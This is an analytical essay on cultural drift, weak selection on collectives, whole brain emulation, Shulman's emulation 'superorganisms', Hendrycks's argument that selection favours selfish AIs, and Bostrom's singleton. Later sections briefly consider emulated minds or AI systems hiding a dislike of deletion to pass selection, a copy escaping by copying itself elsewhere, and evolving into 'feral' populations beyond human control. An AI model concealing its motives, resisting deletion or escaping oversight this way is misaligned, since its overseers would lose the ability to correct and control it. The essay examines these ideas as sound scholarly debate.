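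Hanson argues that cultures now change faster and face weaker selection than they did three hundred years ago. The world's population then doubled about once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease often tested the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists admired for changing basic norms speed up cultural change further. Peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single culture of the world's elite, and cultures hardly ever die. The main selection left is through differences in fertility, which take centuries to have much effect.

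Hanson says that machines and ways of doing business, which individuals can easily try out, are improving at record rates. But he worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as what earns people respect. He mainly suspects that these norms have lowered fertility, but he also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, over-complicated laws and too much spending on education and medicine. If the trend continues, he expects the population and the economy to shrink and innovation to stop, while small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, take over. A group of one million that doubled every twenty years would reach eight billion in about 260 years, though few groups grow that fast for so long.

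His account of the past is open to question. Gwern thinks that selection on cultures was always weak. If so, culture was never finely adapted, and modern people have less to lose. The records from New Guinea give both views some support. Clans died out fairly often, but a custom would still have taken centuries to spread this way, so selection could not have corrected a harmful change quickly.

### Harm or a change of goals?

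Low fertility is biologically maladaptive. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its numbers steady, so at 1.5 each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. Hanson conjectures that weak selection on culture is the cause, but people might have fewer children because contraception lets them choose, or because raising children has become more expensive.

People also dispute whether this is a fault. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that cultural drift mostly affects values, the standards people use to judge whether things are going well, so it is unclear what it would mean for values to be maladaptive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, asks for whom this is a problem, since the Amish replacing today's liberal culture is what one would expect from healthy selection. The losses Hanson mentions,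 such as less innovation and liberty, matter to people who value those things. In the talk, Hanson said that this outcome would be pretty bad but not existential.

Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants should want those descendants to exist. This is a good answer for people with such goals, but someone who wants to end a disease in the next fifty years doesn't need a lineage. Even long-term goals can pass to other people's children. Monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting, though their members have no children. But recruiting works only while other people are having children. A culture that covered nearly the whole world could recruit only from the few groups outside it, and those groups try hard to keep their members.

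Another reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that the trends don't look like drift, because they have a direction, and that they are instead a case of multilevel selection in which members act against the interests of the group. For example, a couple without children has more time and money, but their culture has fewer future members. Hanson partly agrees. He says that people may be returning to a human nature that cultural selection had moved them away from, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Many people would count some of those changes as gains.

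The comparison with selfish behaviour in biology isn't exact. A selfish bird spreads its genes by having more chicks than its flockmates, while people who choose small families have fewer children than their neighbours. Their habit can spread only if enough other people copy it to make up for the smaller number of children who could inherit it. The reading is still useful because it suggests remedies, which the reader listed as policing from above, enforcement among equals and harsher competition between groups. The first two don't require any cultures to die, but they would mean pressing people to have children they don't want. Whether to use them therefore depends on whether the members or the culture should come first.

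### Can reasoning do the work of selection?

If people could foresee what their norms would do, they could correct them without losing any cultures. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) doubts this because he thinks changes in norms are fast but "not mostly driven by reason". A reader of Overcoming Bias agreed that reason has limits but argued that they aren't fundamental. In this reader's view, some people can think sensibly and modestly about the long-term effects of social change, but few others hear them at present. The reader conceded that this partly supports Hanson, since people built the culture that keeps them from being heard. Another reader saw most of what Hanson calls drift as rational norms replacing irrational ones that societies no longer need.

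Norms are hard to reason about because their effects are slow and difficult to separate from those of other changes. If parents change how they bring up children, the results may take thirty years to appear, and much else will have changed by then. Comparing countries helps because it shows what happened where parents kept to the old way. Members of a single world culture would have no other culture to compare theirs with, so they would find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Hanson's point about variety therefore has some force even if selection isn't needed.

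Hanson finds none of the remedies attractive. Splitting the world into many insular groups would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm. Human-level AI would add selection on culture only if it were free to evolve its own cultures, separate from people's. In late 2026, Hanson titled one post *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. He began another, *Directed Culture Trials*, by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Here he emphasises feedback, which selection provides but which can also come from other sources.

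### When is weak selection survivable?

A simple model combines most of these arguments. Suppose the best way of running a collective changes by v units a year. Members find out about each change d years late, and every year they close a fraction a of the gap they can see. Meanwhile, members who benefit from bad arrangements push the collective away from the best one by u units a year. In the long run, the distance between how the collective works and how it should work settles at

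vd + (v + u)/a.

With v = 1, d = 5, a = 0.1 and u = 0, the collective stays 15 units behind. It survives without any rivals as long as it can tolerate being that far behind. If the world changes twice as fast, it falls 30 units behind. It also falls 30 units behind if feedback takes 20 years to arrive instead of five, and in that case even learning ten times as fast would only reduce the distance to 21, still more than the original 15.

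The model assumes that the feedback measures the right thing. If members aim at a proxy that is ten units off, the collective can be ten units further away however fast they learn. Gwern notes that people become real experts only when they practise often, get quick feedback on objective results and work in conditions that don't change much, and few activities meet all three requirements. A weakly selected collective would therefore probably find it easier to maintain sound bridges than sound norms for raising children, even if it gave both the same attention.

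Internal conflict does the most harm when the collective learns slowly, because its effects have longer to build up. In the first example, if members push the collective away by one unit a year, it falls 25 units behind instead of 15. If the collective closed half of the visible gap each year, the same push would add only two units. If members multiply inside the collective, it may also need equivalents of bottlenecks or policing. Otherwise, it may be enough to stop those who profit from a fault controlling the audits that would reveal it.

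Spare resources let a collective fall further behind before it fails, which may be why the companies that started out larger lived longer. But they can also delay feedback, because a rich organisation can go for years before a mistake harms it. Gwern observes that a large company such as Sears can take decades to die, and quotes Thomas Carlyle's remark that almost any falsehood might last if it had a bottomless purse. A collective with large reserves would do well to look for failures before they become serious, for instance by letting its parts try different methods and comparing the results.

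## Would copies of one mind form a lasting collective?

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain that behaves like the original, through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail such as single neurons. To build one, scientists would have to record how the brain's cells behave, map their connections and reproduce both in software. If the result were a working mind, its owner could save it as a file and restore it exactly, so a collective of such minds might avoid much of the decay that other collectives have to repair.

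Matching what a person says and does would not be enough to copy their mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably give a made-up answer.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (The Brighter Side of News) describes a landmark map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a model of the whole brain, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026).

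No human mind has been copied yet, so any claim about how copies would behave is a prediction. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human brain on a computer within decades rather than years. Even the claim to have copied a fly is disputed. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced a virtual fly whose movements came from a map of a real fly's neurons. Critics quoted in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* said a video was not enough proof, and *The digital sphinx* describes a deliberately absurd model that also learned to imitate a fly's behaviour.

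### Workers who accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicts that competition among emulations would produce superorganisms, meaning groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The argument starts from the ease of copying, deleting and restoring software. People get tired and bored and have to sleep, but an employer could save an emulation at its best, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. If a worker's output averages 30 per cent of its peak over a whole day, including sleep, staying at the peak would more than triple that output.

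Shulman expects even more from experiments in education, because their gains build up. An employer could teach a million copies of one emulation in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

Most people would try to escape from an employer that would delete them, so emulations that accepted deletion would be more productive. Shulman thinks some people already hold suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological continuity, not being the same individual. Someone who agrees might find being restored from last night's copy no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk their lives for a country.

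Competition would then spread this willingness to be deleted. Making more copies is profitable as long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its computer, so wages fall until they barely cover the rent. Suppose the rent is 100 a day and self-concerned emulations earn exactly that. A lineage that earns 110 because its members accept deletion can bid the rent up to 105, and the others can no longer afford to run.

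A country could forbid such lineages, but it might fall behind. Shulman thinks emulations could make an economy double every few weeks. If two economies start equal and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the first will be about six times as large after a year.

War might favour superorganisms too. Shulman imagines one power made up of superorganisms and another of self-concerned individuals, either of which could destroy the other by striking first. Retaliation would still kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If the self-concerned individuals struck first, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For the superorganisms, the same loss would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because they could fill new computers with copies. Growing back from 10 per cent takes about 3.3 doublings, or three months if the population doubles every four weeks.

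Copies of one mind may not stay loyal to their collective, since different experiences may change their values. Shulman proposes testing copies of one emulation in staged situations until its motives are clear, then saving that version. Each member would serve for a limited time and agree to be deleted, and a fresh copy of the saved version would take over before the member's values had time to drift.

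### Contracts instead of shared values

Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of these gains don't require shared values, because property, contracts and trade can secure them cheaply. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers long lived on similar terms, starving if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other minds from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rights among copies of one mind would cost little more.

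Shared values don't guarantee coordination. Two copies who want to save a drowning child may each assume the other has gone for help. One of Hanson's readers argued that the content of the values also matters, because copies that all put the individual first would make a poor superorganism.

Hanson also expects value sharing to take a lot of resources. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. For example, three specialists might each score 100 at their own task, while the best all-rounder scores 80 at all three. A group that ran only the all-rounder would lose a fifth of its output. If it kept the specialists, their values might diverge along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson notes that there has been much more value sharing on small scales than on large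 ones, both in evolution and in human organisations. For instance, values are more uniform in a firm than in a nation.

That comparison may be weaker than it seems, because no nation has been able to restore its citizens from a tested backup. But the point about specialists does weaken the last step of Shulman's argument. Restoring a mind from a saved state preserves its values but also erases everything it has learned since. A lawyer restored every evening from a ten-year-old file would stay loyal but would not know how the law had changed since the file was made.

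Shulman allows for saving a new version after a copy has learned something, but each update might change the copy's values in a way that the tests miss. If that happens in one update out of 200, a lineage that updates once a year has a 61 per cent chance of keeping its values for a century. If it updates every month, with the same risk per update, the chance is 0.2 per cent. The group could restore old versions to judge their successors, though a version from a century ago might not understand the successors it was judging.

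The earlier steps are more convincing. If emulations existed, running them at their peak would clearly be productive for short tasks, although a copy that lives for an hour and needs a 20-minute briefing spends a third of its life being briefed. Contracts could secure much of this gain, but they are weakest when the copy's time is up, because a fine doesn't deter someone who is about to die. Whoever controls the computer can delete the copy anyway, but a copy that dreads deletion may work badly or try to escape, so willing members would still have some advantage.

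Contracts would be least able to replace shared values in the war, since few people would agree to a 90 per cent chance of death. Even there, self-concerned emulations might take the risk if they had backups and considered being restored from one a form of survival.

Hanson concedes that everyone doing a certain range of work might be a copy of the same intensely trained emulation, and that such workers would coordinate a bit better. So Hanson's and Shulman's accounts both allow for large clans within a trade. But Hanson sees no reason to expect the same across a civilisation, and Shulman's argument about productivity doesn't give a reason to expect it.

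### What exact copying does to selection

Firms pass on their traits poorly, which is one reason selection has produced few adaptations in them. Exact copying would remove that obstacle. A successful group of emulations could found a hundred daughter groups with the same members and records. Later generations could then build on its improvements, as Yudkowsky's conditions for evolution require. Frequently replacing members with fresh copies from one saved state would also limit competition within each group, much as growing from a single cell limits competition among an animal's cells.

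Selection needs differences, and exact copying can remove them. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky discusses microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, suggested encrypting the machines' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. A copying error would then produce a device that didn't work, instead of a slightly different one that selection could favour. Assembly mistakes wouldn't normally pass to the next generation either, because each device would hand on the original encrypted instructions.

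An assembly error could still copy itself, for example if a robot arm that leaves out one atom builds another arm that leaves out the same atom. Yudkowsky imagines an error like this that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The faster type would need about 100 million generations to double its numbers relative to the normal type. But a population that started with one device and doubled every generation would run out of atoms in the observable universe after about 266 generations, so hardly any evolution could take place before then.

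A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a single round of selection can do harm. If one device loses the circuit that makes it stop copying itself, and its descendants inherit the defect, they could multiply out of control without evolving anything complex.

Replacing copies from a saved state would protect a group of minds much as encryption protects the devices, because whatever a copy learns or comes to want disappears with it. However, new copies would presumably read notes left by earlier ones, and an argument against deletion could spread through those notes even if the saved state stayed the same. A copy that found the argument convincing and managed to copy itself elsewhere would resemble the device without a stopping circuit.

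Uniformity also limits the group's abilities. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that variety makes a population less vulnerable, which is why farmers plant different seeds. Variety also improves decisions. In Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's gain in accuracy over a single voter depends on voters judging independently. If 101 identical copies see the same evidence, they all vote the same way, so their majority is right no more often than a single copy.

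Identical copies would never face the discursive dilemma, because they would all agree on every question. Such a group would be coherent but not distinct from its members in Pettit's sense. Once the copies specialised, they could correct one another's mistakes, but they would also need a way to reconcile their judgments.

### Domesticated or feral?

If copied minds differ, how they evolve depends partly on who decides which ones to copy. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, new ones resemble old ones and some spread more than others. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Kin and group selection might make them cooperate with one another, but he doesn't expect that cooperation to extend to people.

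Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders tend not to let aggressive ones reproduce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. They think that AI systems are still domesticated and that even a competitive market needn't make them selfish, because the people selecting them can look ahead. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, though, since people have also bred fighting dogs.

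Whether emulations are more like domesticated or feral animals depends on who controls the saved files. A superorganism that tests different versions and chooses which to run is breeding its own members. Emulations that paid their own rent and copied themselves whenever they could afford to would be closer to feral.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is also less reassuring for emulations than for other software. One objection to it is that an AI system might hide its selfishness to get through selection. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That reply doesn't work for emulations of people, because natural selection has already given people a strong interest in staying alive, so an emulation could dislike deletion and hide it from the start.

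They add that highly intelligent systems would probably direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Superorganisms might well do so, but they would still compete with each other. Shulman expects this competition to push groups to change their members' minds in ways that raise output, at some risk of insanity or altered values. A group that refused might no longer be able to afford its computers.

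### A collective without rivals

A single authority could stop this competition. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or even many cultures that had come to share the same values. A singleton is the extreme case of a collective that ends selection on itself, because it has no rivals and can stop any from arising. Bostrom says it could also change which traits succeed among its inhabitants, for example by taxing some kinds of copying.

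Shulman thinks copied minds would make a singleton easier to form. Two states that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Regularly restoring the inspectors from saved states would stop them from using what they had learned to plan an attack. A larger version of this scheme could unite many superorganisms, with perhaps one official for every resident. Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

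Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because societies have grown from bands to states and international bodies. He adds that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control could prevent internal challenges. Hanson's objections also apply here, since the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions and their values may diverge. But a singleton could devote far more resources to loyalty than a competing firm could, because no rival could exploit the waste. Hanson's objections are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that superorganisms would grow into a singleton than to expect an established one to break up.

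Even loyal officials might not preserve the founders' goals. If the founders had told them to protect free elections, the officials would eventually have to decide whether a person who makes a million copies of herself gets a million votes. Fresh copies of one official would probably all give the same answer. But they would also read earlier rulings, and a long series of rulings could move the policy far from what the founders meant.

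A singleton that kept its goals might have bad ones. Bostrom points out that when a state stagnates today, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and reformers can learn from its neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. He suggests that a good singleton might contain a variety of societies to reduce the danger, though that would also give values more room to diverge.

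Rivals could also reappear if emulations spread far into space. Bostrom doesn't count a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach, and Shulman thinks a singleton would have to form before emulations dispersed too far into space. Otherwise, colonies could compete to expand, and those that put nearly all their resources into spreading faster might end up with most of the territory.
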